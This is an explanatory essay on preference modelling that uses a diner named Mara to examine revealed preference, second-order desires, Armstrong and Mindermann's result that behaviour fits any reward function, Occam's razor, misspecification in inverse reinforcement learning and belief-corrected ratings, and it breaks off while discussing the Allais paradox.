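# Can inconsistent meta-preferences settle how to model a person's preferences?

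## What is chosen when someone models a person's preferences?

A preference is a person's own comparison of one thing with another. She prefers tea to coffee if tea is better by her own standards. Economists, moral philosophers and designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems all try to find out what people prefer, but they can't observe preferences directly, so they infer them from what people do and say. This requires assumptions about how behaviour relates to what a person wants, and different assumptions yield different preferences. People also have preferences about their own preferences, called meta-preferences. An obvious proposal is to use these to choose the assumptions, but they may conflict, give no answer, or change with how someone asks about them.

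### Mara and the dessert

Mara orders dessert most nights and regrets it afterwards. When she is calm, such as in the afternoon, she tells people she wants to stop. People can agree on these facts and still ask what Mara wants.

One answer is that Mara's actions show what she wants. She could have declined the dessert and didn't, so she prefers having it. We can call this the choice model, which has a long history in economics as revealed preference. In the simplest version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a person finds X at least as good as Y if she chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices, with no mention of mental states, but most economists did not go that far.

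On the statement model, Mara's calm statements show what she wants and the dessert is a lapse. Some welfare economists reason similarly, using a method that *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* describes and criticizes. When a person's decisions conflict with defensible assumptions about rational choice, the economist treats the decisions as mistakes and reconstructs what the person would have chosen if nothing had distorted their reasoning. The paper argues that this method tacitly assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Applied to Mara, the criticism is that nobody has shown there is an inner Mara who never wanted the dessert.

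The two-selves model treats both of Mara's preferences as real instead of searching for a single true one. She wants dessert in the evening, but in the afternoon she wants to give it up. Such reversals are fairly common. The Encyclopedia's example is a person who would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow, yet would rather have two apples in 51 days than one in 50. Some philosophers attribute these reversals to weakness of will or an illusion about the future. Others, following Derek Parfit, think of a person as a succession of overlapping selves, so the evening Mara may owe the afternoon Mara no more deference than she owes anyone else. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* distinguishes a person who alternates between several preferences, as Mara does, from a person whose one preference changes with experience. If she had given up dessert in March and never wanted it again, the second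 description would fit her better, and there would be much less disagreement about how to model her preferences.

Suppose Mara has a helper, either a friend or a piece of software, who books her tables and places her orders. A helper who accepts the choice model orders dessert and learns over time which one she likes best. A helper who accepts the statement model books restaurants with no dessert menu and may ignore what she asks for at nine in the evening. A helper who accepts the two-selves model has to find a compromise between the two selves, perhaps dessert on two nights a week, and can't just obey whichever one is speaking. All three helpers have the same facts and are trying to give Mara what she wants.

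### What the helpers assume

The helpers differ in their normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a person's preference or as her error. Observation alone cannot establish these assumptions. "Calm statements outrank evening orders" is an example. A preference model is a set of normative assumptions that turns facts about a person into a statement of what she prefers.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the idea a mathematical form. They were writing about machines that try to infer what people want by watching them, and they need three terms. A policy, written π, is a full description of what a person does in every situation. A reward function, R, is a numerical statement of how much she values each outcome or action (theirs runs from −1 to 1). A planner, p, is the function that turns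 her reward function into a policy, including all her biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function together account for the person's behaviour if

p(R) = π.

When the waiter comes, Mara's policy is to order. On the choice model, her reward function gives ordering 1 and declining 0, and her planner picks the option with the higher score. On the statement model, her reward function gives ordering 0 and declining 1, and her planner usually picks the higher score but picks the lower one when someone shows her a dessert menu. Both pairs of reward function and planner lead her to place the same order. The two-selves model fits the notation less neatly, because Armstrong and Mindermann give each human one reward function. One can let Mara's rewards depend on the time of day or treat her as two agents with a reward function each, and the choice between these is a further assumption.

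A helper who could predict every order Mara will ever place would know π perfectly but still could not infer R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this result in general.

The choice model also makes assumptions, even though it sticks to what people do. Erna, another diner from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, politely takes nothing when her host offers her the last apple in the fruit basket. She would have taken the apple if the basket had also held an orange. Somebody who reads her preferences straight off her choices must conclude that an orange she does not eat makes apples more attractive to her. The sensible reading is that she likes apples and dislikes being rude, but to reach it we have to assume something about which of her motives are at work.

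Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, makes the same point formally. Once people act on principle as well as on self-interest, each choice fits several combinations of underlying preferences, so their preferences can't be inferred from their choices alone. To infer anything, he has to add conditions, one of which is that an observed choice is as likely to reveal a self-interested preference as a principled one. That may be a reasonable assumption in the absence of other information, but it isn't based on observation.

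Inferring preferences from statements also requires assumptions. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people do not always report their preferences honestly, and that the phrasing of a question can sway the answer. The statement model has to treat Mara's afternoon remarks as reports from someone with special access to her own mind, though they could also be classed as more behaviour, like ordering cake.

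### Preferences about preferences

Mara may have her own views on how her preferences should be modelled. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, which of them should count, or how they should be worked out. Three writers gave the idea its standard forms in the 1970s.

In a 1971 article on free will, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a first-order desire. Pomona College's course notes on the article describe his example of a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving but has no wish to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire, but he does not want to act on the craving. An unwilling addict, by contrast, wants her desire to abstain to be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt called this stronger kind of second-order desire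 a second-order volition, and he thought such volitions were essential to being a person. He used the term "wanton" for a creature that has none and does not care which of its desires it acts on.

Richard Jeffrey turned from single desires to comparisons, in "Preference among Preferences", which The Journal of Philosophy (1974) published. His device is to let a statement of preference be one of the things that a person compares. Write "S pref A" for "she prefers smoking to abstaining". A smoker who wishes she were otherwise then satisfies two formulas at once:

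S pref A, and (A pref S) pref (S pref A).

A smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining, yet would prefer to prefer abstaining. If she cares about her preferences only for what they lead her to do, she ought to be glad of her preference for smoking, since it leads her to do what she prefers. So her preference about her preferences makes sense only if she judges them by something other than how she now ranks the outcomes, such as the sort of person she would like to be.

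The economist Amartya Sen proposed that a person can rank whole preference orderings. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he attacked the habit of giving each person one ordering and expecting it to describe her interests, welfare, ideals and actual choices. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asked, in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes. The prisoner's dilemma shows how ranking orderings can help. Each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray than if both keep quiet. A prisoner's selfish ordering puts betrayal first, but she may rank that ordering below one in which her partner's sentence matters as much as her own. If both prisoners act as though they held the second ordering, both get lighter sentences than if they act selfishly. Sen's rankings of orderings are often moral in this way.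 Silva-Leander goes further and defines meta-preferences as the ones that members of a group share, which would exclude Mara's private wish to eat less sugar, though the broader definition includes it.

Mara wants her wish to stop to be the one that moves her at nine in the evening, but this vindicates the statement model only for someone who already assumes that second-order preferences outrank first-order ones. Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. An exercise in the Pomona notes is to find a person who would be freer if she acted on the desires she wishes she didn't have. Mara could be such a person, since her afternoon resolve might only reflect her mother's views.

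### How meta-preferences fail

Even if everyone agrees to use Mara's meta-preferences to choose among the three models, the meta-preferences can fail to settle the choice in at least four ways.

A person's meta-preferences may be contradictory, meaning that they support incompatible preference models. Mara wants to run her life by her considered judgement, but she also wants to be a spontaneous person who doesn't scrutinize her pleasures. She already wanted both before anyone asked her about dessert.

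They may instead be underdefined, and give no verdict until someone puts the question in a particular way, or none at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of incomplete preferences distinguishes three kinds of gap. Some have a single answer, which the person would reach if she thought about it. Others she could fill in several ways, with nothing to determine which. A third kind she cannot fill at all, because the considerations do not share a scale, as in the Encyclopedia's example of a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. If Mara's gap is of the first kind, the helper need only wait, but if it is of the second, asking her partly creates the answer. *Toy model 6 rationality and partial preferences* considers explaining a contradiction to the person and letting her rule on it, and concedes that her ruling can depend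 on the phrasing. Mara says no when asked whether her impulses should govern her, and also when asked whether she must justify every pleasure to her stricter self. It can be very hard for an outsider to tell whether such answers expose an old contradiction or whether the questions produced both answers on the spot.

Meta-preferences may also change over time. At thirty, Mara thinks discipline should win. At fifty, after an illness, she thinks she gave it far too much weight. Such a change differs from a conditional preference. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* gives the example of someone who wants apples during the week and oranges at weekends, and who may have one steady preference for variety. The same post notes that people can be wrong today about what they will want tomorrow, and gives this as a reason to assess preferences over a stretch of time. Doing so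 helps identify a preference for variety, but it does not tell the helper whether Mara had the better view of which preferences count at thirty or at fifty.

Some meta-preferences refer to themselves. If Mara asks her helper to disregard her opinions about her own preferences, that request is itself such an opinion, so a helper who follows it has a reason to disregard it. More commonly, Mara might say while calm that what she says while calm should count, which includes that statement.

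Mara might hope to resolve these difficulties by adjusting her particular judgements and general principles to each other until they fit together, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

### Mara and the designer

The meta-preferences discussed so far have all been Mara's. Whoever builds the helper also has meta-preferences, and these can enter the model without anyone noticing. In what follows, Mara is the subject, and the person who decides how to model her is the designer. A designer may be an economist, a programmer, or a friend with strong opinions about sugar.

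Recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or songs, are a good example. Franklin and colleagues report that the industry infers what users like from their past behaviour, and has widely abandoned systems that use users' own ratings because those predict behaviour less well. That is a good reason for a firm that wants people to keep clicking, but a poor reason to think that clicks show what people want, since the choice model and the statement model of Mara predict the same dessert. The firm has chosen a model to suit its own aims, without considering the user's view of which of her preferences matter.

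The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that paternalism is difficult to avoid when outsiders decide which of a person's preferences are important. A designer who wants to avoid it will want to defer to the person's meta-preferences, and this is probably the most attractive policy. But it is also the designer's own normative assumption, which Mara never asked for and might reject.

### The puzzle

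1. To say what a person prefers, one must adopt a preference model.
2. Different preference models can attribute different preferences to the same person on the same facts, and someone who tries to help her will act differently depending on the model.
3. Observation alone does not show which preference model is right.
4. If observation does not decide, then either the person's own meta-preferences decide or somebody else's judgement does.
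5. A person's meta-preferences may be contradictory, underdefined, unstable over time or self-referring, and they are themselves preferences, so finding out what they are takes a preference model.
6. So unless some procedure can draw a verdict from meta-preferences in that condition, somebody other than Mara decides what Mara wants.

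## Why can observation not make the choice?

Watching Mara for longer would not be enough to work out what she wants. The observer that Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind already knows her whole policy, including how she orders when she is tired, abroad or eating alone. Differences between those orders might give us a clue, but he knows them all and still can't infer her reward function.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, and computer scientists already knew that the result could be ambiguous. Doubling all of Mara's rewards, for example, would change neither her behaviour nor her preferences, so that ambiguity is harmless. Other ambiguities disappear once the observer has watched a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe arises because people are not perfectly rational, and observing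 them in more environments need not remove it.

### One slice of cake

Suppose the waiter offers Mara cake or a salad, and she takes the cake. To explain her choice, we need a planner and a reward for each dish.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy. Whatever R and π are, there is some planner p for which

p(R) = π.

The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that ignores the rewards and always produces π, so that it fits π with any reward function. Mara, for example, might value salad at 1 and cake at −1 but have a planner that orders cake regardless. We can learn little about the planner from her behaviour either. Any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function, so her ordering cake rules out only planners that never lead to cake, such as one that always picks the greenest thing on the menu.

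Three of the pairs that fit are so crude that Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

| Pair | What the planner does | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What a helper who believes it will order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Picks the option with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the option with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Salad |
| Indifferent | Picks cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Anything |

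The same recipes work for a whole life. The greedy pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The anti-greedy pair reverses the sign of those rewards and uses a planner that seeks the lowest reward. The indifferent pair puts the whole policy into the planner and gives the person no preferences.

The greedy pair is the choice model of Mara. It is called "degenerate" because it fits everybody perfectly and counts no action as a mistake. If Mara dropped the cake on the floor and trod in it, the model would imply that she wanted to tread in it. Economists have nevertheless used revealed preference for decades, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that it is often a good enough approximation.

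They see their theorem as an instance of David Hume's point that descriptions of how things are do not imply how they ought to be without an added assumption. The comparison is a little loose, because what Mara wants looks like a fact about her, not a duty. But calling her order a mistake means judging it by a standard, and her behaviour does not supply that standard.

### The cost of a wrong guess

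Perhaps a cautious helper could find something to do that is tolerable whatever Mara wants. To test this, we need a measure of how badly he might do. The regret of the helper's policy π under a reward function R is the best total reward that anyone could have expected to get, minus the total that π can expect:

Reg(π, R) = best possible value under R − value of π under R.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents whose information about rewards may be corrupt. For any policy the helper follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function. The helper cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits Mara's behaviour.

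It is easy to see where the half comes from. Reverse the sign of R, so that the worst outcomes become the best. The regret of π under −R is then the distance between π and the worst possible result under R, and so

Reg(π, R) + Reg(π, −R) = best value under R − worst value under R.

At least one of the two regrets must be half the total or more. If we choose R to maximize the gap between best and worst, we get the bound.

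For the cake and the salad, rewards run from −1 to 1, so the largest possible regret is 2. A helper who orders cake has that regret if Mara values cake at −1 and salad at 1. In the same case, a helper who tosses a coin gets an average reward of 0 when he could have got 1, so his average regret is 1. A helper who assumes nothing about how Mara makes decisions cannot guarantee a lower regret by any other method, even if he has watched her for forty years.

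This is a worst case over all reward functions, and most of them are absurd. For example, nobody who has met Mara thinks she hates cake and orders it by reflex. So we might get further by giving the absurd explanations less weight.

### Occam's razor

In other fields, the usual response to a result like this is to prefer simple hypotheses, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann make it precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A million nines in a row have much lower complexity than a million random digits, because a very short program can print the nines. A simplicity prior gives each pair of planner and reward function a starting probability, which is lower for more complex pairs. The observer then discards the pairs that do not fit Mara's policy and hopes that a sensible pair ends up the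 most probable.

Unfortunately, the degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit. Take any pair (p, R) that produces π. The instruction "apply p to R" is very short, so π can't be much more complex than the pair. Now start from a program for π and build the greedy pair. Its reward function returns 1 if the action matches π and 0 otherwise, and its planner is a loop that looks for the largest number. That takes a few lines of code, and so do the anti-greedy and indifferent pairs. So if K stands for complexity and c for a small constant,

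K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c.

Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that a pair (p, R) and its opposite (−p, −R) are about equally complex. The planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, and adding two minus signs takes very little code.

In the opposite of the statement model, Mara gets −1 for declining dessert and 0 for ordering it, and she picks the option with the lower score except when someone shows her a menu. This Mara loves dessert but turns it down all afternoon, and gets what she wants only when she is shown a menu. It is a ridiculous account of her, but it predicts the same orders as the statement model and takes about as many words to state.

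Both proofs depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which a single character stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs a very long description. Something's complexity in any two languages differs by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, meaning those that can express a few basic operations in short programs, such as applying a planner to a reward function, negating either one, or turning a policy into the reward function that favours it. They admit that how short these programs must be is a matter of intuition. The requirement is mild, and ordinary programming languages probably meet it. Deliberately picking a language in which the statement model is short amounts to assuming that model.

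Other measures of simplicity are not much better. Counting running time as well as length does not exclude the indifferent pair, which takes no longer to run than π. The greedy planner seems wasteful because it runs π once for every option on the menu, but it can avoid this if it can inspect the reward function's code, detect π there, and run π directly. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as a Mara who is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

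The razor can't reliably distinguish a pair from its opposite, and it ranks the degenerate pairs near the top. We don't know whether it ranks the reasonable pair any lower. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it does, but they can't state the conjecture exactly. A "reasonable" pair is one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, and anyone who could define that precisely would be close to solving the whole problem.

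Their main argument for the conjecture is that a reasonable pair must contain a lot of information about Mara's mistakes. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair must specify how strong this effect is in Mara for each kind of goods, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. Under the greedy and indifferent pairs Mara never makes a mistake, and under the anti-greedy pair she makes one at every step. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of rationality vary, so a reasonable pair must also contain information about whoever is judging. They also point out that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple route from behaviour to preferences for a very long time without finding one.

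### Is the sensible pair the simplest?

One critic has replied that Occam's razor may be enough after all, and it's a good reply. Suppose the shortest program for Mara's behaviour contains the sensible pair, which is her real planner and her real reward function. Anyone who builds a degenerate pair has to start from a program for π, so the degenerate pairs would consist of the sensible pair and a few extra lines. They would be slightly more complex, and by Occam's razor we should choose the sensible pair. Everything that Armstrong and Mindermann prove is consistent with this argument. The sensible pair may be enormously complex, but so is Mara, and the argument only requires that no simpler program behaves as she does.

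The critic also thinks the argument proves too much, because it would make Occam's razor useless in physics as well, and hardly anybody believes that. Physicists explain the history of the universe with laws and initial conditions. Someone could instead propose that the universe began as a void, with a single law listing everything that happened next, or that the initial condition contains the entire history and the laws do nothing. These proposals are the physics equivalents of the degenerate pairs, and they are nearly as simple as the simplest account. The true laws are also complicated, and physicists are still looking for them.

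This seriously weakens the conjecture. Most of the arguments for it show only that the reasonable pair is complex, when they need to show that it is more complex than the policy requires. The argument from Mara's mistakes is better, because a program that specifies her behaviour and her mistakes should be longer than one that specifies only her behaviour. But this does not hold if a short calculation can derive the mistakes from the behaviour, and the critic suggests that there may be one, by way of the program that produces the behaviour. Nobody has found such a calculation. Whether one exists depends on how human brains work, and it would be rash to be very confident either way.

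Even if the critic is right about that, observation does not get us very far. For one thing, we still have to choose between the sensible pair and its opposite, which differ by only a few symbols. In a typical simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a ten-bit difference would favour one pair by about a thousand to one. But changing the programming language could easily move the difference by ten bits in either direction. Physicists can call either electric charge positive without consequence, but a helper who gets the sign of Mara's reward function wrong will work hard to give her whatever she likes least.

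We trust Occam's razor because people who prefer simple theories tend to make better predictions. But all the pairs that fit Mara's policy make the same predictions about what she will do in every situation, real or hypothetical. The critic can answer that physicists also want more than predictions, because they want to know what would have happened if things had gone differently. But physicists can often investigate such a question by setting up a similar case and observing the result. No similar case would help with Mara, because the policy already covers them all. So the razor's success at prediction gives us no reason to think that the simplest pair contains the reward function a friend should act on.

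Suppose there are two accounts of Mara's behavior. In the first, she wants to give up dessert but gives in when she sees a menu, smells butter, celebrates a birthday or has a bad day at work. In the second, she likes dessert and likes to sound disciplined. The second account is much shorter. Some of her friends would believe it for that reason, and others would think it unfair to her. Those who believe it assume that the simplest account of what a person does is also the right account of what she wants. They may be right, but this too is a normative assumption. The critic suspects that the shortest program for a human being would not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. It would have many parts, and people would have to argue about which to respect and which to correct.

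### Learning how people go wrong

In practice, designers don't start from simplicity alone. They assume something definite about how people decide. The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, also called Boltzmann-rational, which means that they usually pick the better option but sometimes slip. For the cake and the salad, the probability that Mara orders cake is

P(cake) = e^R(cake) / (e^R(cake) + e^R(salad)).

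If she takes the cake on four evenings out of five, then under the noisy-rationality model R(cake) − R(salad) = ln 4, or about 1.4, so she prefers cake and the salads were slips. Under the statement model, she prefers salad and the cakes were slips. Armstrong and Mindermann note that noisy rationality explains several sets of data on human behaviour better than perfect rationality does, but that it becomes inaccurate when people repeatedly make mistakes in the same direction. It would treat a mistake she makes most evenings as a firm preference.

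Some researchers therefore build in specific biases, such as a tendency to overvalue what is immediate. Others have tried to learn the biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues made an early attempt in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). According to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Shah and colleagues learned the model of behaviour and the reward function in separate steps, and concluded that the approach faced serious practical difficulties. The separation matters because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems concern an observer who must learn both at once from the same behaviour.

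But to learn how Mara goes wrong before we know what she wants in restaurants, we need other cases in which we already know what she wants. We might ask her to win as many tokens as she can in a game, and record her mistakes. We then have to assume that she is trying to win tokens, and that she goes wrong about cake in the same way as she does about tokens. Perhaps she is impulsive in games but knows exactly what she is doing at dinner. More data about either activity will not test whether she goes wrong in the same way in both.

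*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild faults in a model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the reward function inferred with it. The paper also cites more encouraging experimental evidence from a 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan, in which the errors were large when the model was wrong but shrank as it improved. Skalse and Abate study the three models most common in the field: perfect rationality, noisy rationality, and a variant of noisy rationality called maximal causal entropy. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), shows that an observer who assumes perfect rationality has no margin for error, while one who assumes noisy rationality can be wrong in many ways and still get a usable answer. Maximal causal entropy falls between the two.

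The discount factor shows how this can happen. It is a number γ, between 0 and 1, that measures how much a reward tomorrow is worth compared with the same reward today. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's γ differs from the person's, however slightly, none of the three models can guarantee a small error. Roughly, this is because an observer can't detect rewards that cancel out. With γ = 0.9, for example, a bonus of 90 today exactly cancels a penalty of 100 tomorrow, so a person whose rewards included many such pairs would behave just as she would without them. If γ is really 0.91, the penalty outweighs the bonus by 1. If the bonus is 90 million and the penalty 100 million, the difference is a million, which can outweigh everything else the person cares about.

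This result concerns what an observer can guarantee. A sensible programmer would not attribute bonuses of 90 million to Mara, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their standard is strict and that weaker guarantees may be possible. They also point out that all three models discount the future at a constant rate, which people often don't do. A person who did would not change her mind between afternoon and evening just because the dessert was closer, so the standard models leave out one likely cause of Mara's trouble. Some researchers have built models with a changing rate, but the designer must then decide whether her impatience at nine o'clock belongs in the planner, as a bias, or in the reward function, as a taste.

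The mathematics also assumes that there is a truth about Mara's preferences and that it takes the form of a reward function. Skalse and Abate ask how far a mistaken observer's inferred reward function will differ from the true one, which cannot be measured unless a true one exists. Given that assumption, their work rules out an easy answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, that any halfway sensible view of human error will do.

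### Correcting for false beliefs

When people make a mistake because they are wrong about the facts, rather than through a failure of will, it seems much easier to say what they really want. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies this problem for people who rate the behaviour of AI systems that they don't fully understand. In one early experiment, people who watched a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes praised it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If we know that they thought the hand had the ball, we can still correctly infer that they wanted it to grasp the ball.

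In their theory, each piece of behaviour has certain features to a greater or lesser degree, and the person attaches a reward to each feature. Her rating is

rating = sum over features of (how strongly she believes the feature is present × her reward for it).

If we know a person's beliefs, her ratings give us a set of linear equations that we can solve for her rewards. In the paper's example, a child rates four stories that vary in rule-breaking, jumbled storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. From her ratings of −3, 1, 0 and 4, we can work out that her rewards are −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for jumbled storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. She would like a scary story told out of order, with no rule-breaking and no moral lesson.

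Some ambiguity remains if a change in the rewards could alter the real value of some outcome without altering any rating. For example, suppose a reviewer never notices the security hole in a piece of code. Her ratings then fit any attitude to security holes, even liking them, so a system that learns from her might come to favour unsafe code. The ambiguity can disappear if she also rates code in which she does notice a hole, even if she still misses the first one.

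This is only an apparent counterexample to Armstrong and Mindermann. The ratings can determine the rewards exactly, but Lang and Forré assume that we already know which features matter to the person, how strongly she believes each is present, and how her beliefs and rewards combine into a rating. They acknowledge that a model with a single feature called "goodness" can always explain a person's ratings, but that we would have to know her values already to know that model. They also suggest ways to build a usable model with the help of large AI systems, and describe these ideas as preliminary.

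Suppose Mara rates a frozen yoghurt highly because she thinks it contains no sugar. A method that corrects for false beliefs will get her wishes right where a naive observer would get them wrong. Now suppose she rates cake highly at nine in the evening and poorly at three in the afternoon, and knows exactly what is in it both times, so there is no false belief to correct. We must still assume that a rating shows what a person wants once we have allowed for her factual errors, and people disagree about whether that assumption holds for Mara.

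### Brains, charity and evolution

The theorems concern behaviour, so they don't cover the evidence someone might get by examining Mara's brain. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how such evidence might help. Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, which only a pair of tens in his hand could beat, but he has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his manner that he will. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact negatives of each other, but she makes the same move.

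If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code. A program that wants money estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is more than one half. A program that wants Bob estimates the chance from his behaviour and calls if it is less than one half. So knowing how a decision was made can distinguish explanations that fit the same decision. But this works only if the part of the program labelled "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning, and brains don't have labels. A scanner might find one process in Mara that responds to cake and another that is active when she makes her afternoon resolutions. This might well count against some of the models, but we would still need to assume that one process is her wanting something and the other is interference.

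Philosophers have long known that interpretation needs some such assumption. Donald Davidson argued that we can't make sense of a stranger at all unless we assume that most of her beliefs are true and her thinking is largely coherent. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and asked how we could work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Both relied, among other constraints, on a principle of charity, under which an interpreter avoids attributing foolish beliefs and desires to people when more sensible ones would fit.

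The principle of charity rules out the anti-greedy model of Mara, but it is much less useful for choosing between the models that people actually defend. An interpreter who is charitable to her orders will conclude that she likes dessert and has every right to it, while one who is charitable to her afternoon remarks will conclude that she has a sound plan and a weakness. The interpreter has to decide whether to favor the orders or the remarks. What counts as "sensible" also depends on the interpreter's standards, so two people with different views about indulgence could both apply the principle faithfully and disagree.

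The purpose of the interpretation also matters. Daniel Dennett defends the "intentional stance", in which we treat a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires because this helps us predict it. *preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts this with a "preference stance", which people take to find out what somebody wants so that they can satisfy it. If the intentional stance leads us to expect the wrong dessert, Mara's order will reveal the mistake, but a preference stance may attribute the wrong wishes to her and still predict every order correctly.

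We can't infer what Mara prefers from the evolutionary function of her desires unless we assume that she endorses that function, or that it doesn't matter whether she does. A taste for sugar presumably helped people survive when sugar was scarce, which explains why Mara has the taste but doesn't show that she wants to store fat for the winter. Armstrong and Mindermann consider using evolution to identify errors in behaviour without relying on anyone's opinion, since some apparent biases may be economical ways to use a limited brain in the environment where our ancestors lived. They object that this would be extremely hard to carry out, and that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's goals, which they are not.

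Finally, a moral realist believes that there are moral facts which don't depend on what anyone thinks. Perhaps one of these facts is that people ought to respect Mara's considered judgement, or that they ought to leave her dinner alone. If so, there might be a correct preference model for a helper to use, and we would have missed it by looking only at her behaviour. But most of these moral facts would concern how to treat Mara. It could be wrong to order her a cake even if she wants one. So the realist needs a further assumption that connects what is right with what she prefers. The realist also has to find out what the moral facts are, and nobody expects to do that by observing which desserts she chooses.

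### Is there an inner Mara to find?

All the methods so far look for something behind Mara's behaviour that may not exist. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to economists who picture a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. Modelling a person as a planner and a reward function makes much the same division. The reward function is a complete and orderly set of values, and the planner contains all the confusion that keeps the person from acting on them. If this picture is wrong for welfare economics, it is hard to see why it would be right for machine learning.

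The objection is strong against anyone who thinks Mara has a true reward function that better instruments will one day detect. Nobody has found such a function in her head, though it is easy to assume there is one because every equation contains an R.

The theorems still hold, because they apply to any proposed pair, whether or not it describes two real parts of a mind. A defender of the method can also treat the reward function as a handy summary of what would count as doing well by Mara, made for a helper who has to decide what to do at nine o'clock. That seems a fair defence, but it means that choosing among the possible summaries is choosing what the helper should try to do for her. The designer can then no longer describe his assumption as a guess about a hidden fact that later evidence might confirm.

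### From the data to meta-preferences

It is tempting to pass straight from these results to Mara's own opinion:

1. Mara's behaviour fits every reward function.
2. So, to say what she prefers, one needs a normative assumption that her behaviour does not supply.
3. So her meta-preferences should supply it.

The step from 1 to 2 is sound for behaviour, and the other kinds of evidence have each needed an assumption of their own. But 3 does not follow from 2, because showing that the data leave a question open does not show who is entitled to answer it. Armstrong and Mindermann draw a different conclusion. They observe that people judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so people must share some normative assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. A designer could try to find those assumptions and build them in without asking Mara for her view.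 He could also follow his own judgement or a moral theory, or he could decline to choose a model and look for a course of action that does fairly well on several.

Reaching 3 requires the further premise that Mara has special authority over how others interpret her. Many people would accept this, and there are good reasons to, since it's her dinner and she has to live with the regret. But it's a moral claim, and no theorem about planners and rewards supports it.

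The helper also has to find out what Mara's meta-preferences are. Saying "Listen to me when I'm calm" is an action, so it is part of her policy. That policy fits every reward function, including one under which she wants nobody to listen to her and says otherwise to please her mother. So her meta-preferences can't supply the first normative assumption. Somebody has to assume, for instance, that Mara usually means what she says about her own preferences.

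That assumption is fairly modest, and most of her friends already make it. If they needed no other, and Mara's remarks about her preferences then fit only one model, she would have settled nearly everything herself. Whether she can depends on how well those remarks agree with one another.

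## How inconsistent are people's preferences about their own preferences?

Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have studied this question by asking people which rules they want their choices to follow. Decision theorists call these rules axioms. One example is that anyone who picks cake over pie, and pie over ice cream, should pick cake over ice cream. A person who wants her choices to follow this rule has a meta-preference, because she has a view about how her preferences should be worked out. Axioms suit experiments well because an experimenter can ask someone which ones she accepts, observe her breaking one, and see how she responds.

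### Savage's second thoughts

In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais put two imaginary choices to the statistician Leonard Savage. In a common version, the first choice is between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million, and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of five million in the second.

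This pair of answers violates Savage's own theory. Suppose each gamble is a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay a million whichever option you take. In the second, they pay nothing either way. So only tickets 1 to 11 can give you a reason to favour one option, and they offer the same comparison both times: a million on every ticket, or five million on ten of them and nothing on the other. This reasoning relies on what Savage called the sure-thing principle. Yet he first gave the popular answers himself, then noticed the conflict and changed one of them. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) quotes him as writing that he had "corrected an error".

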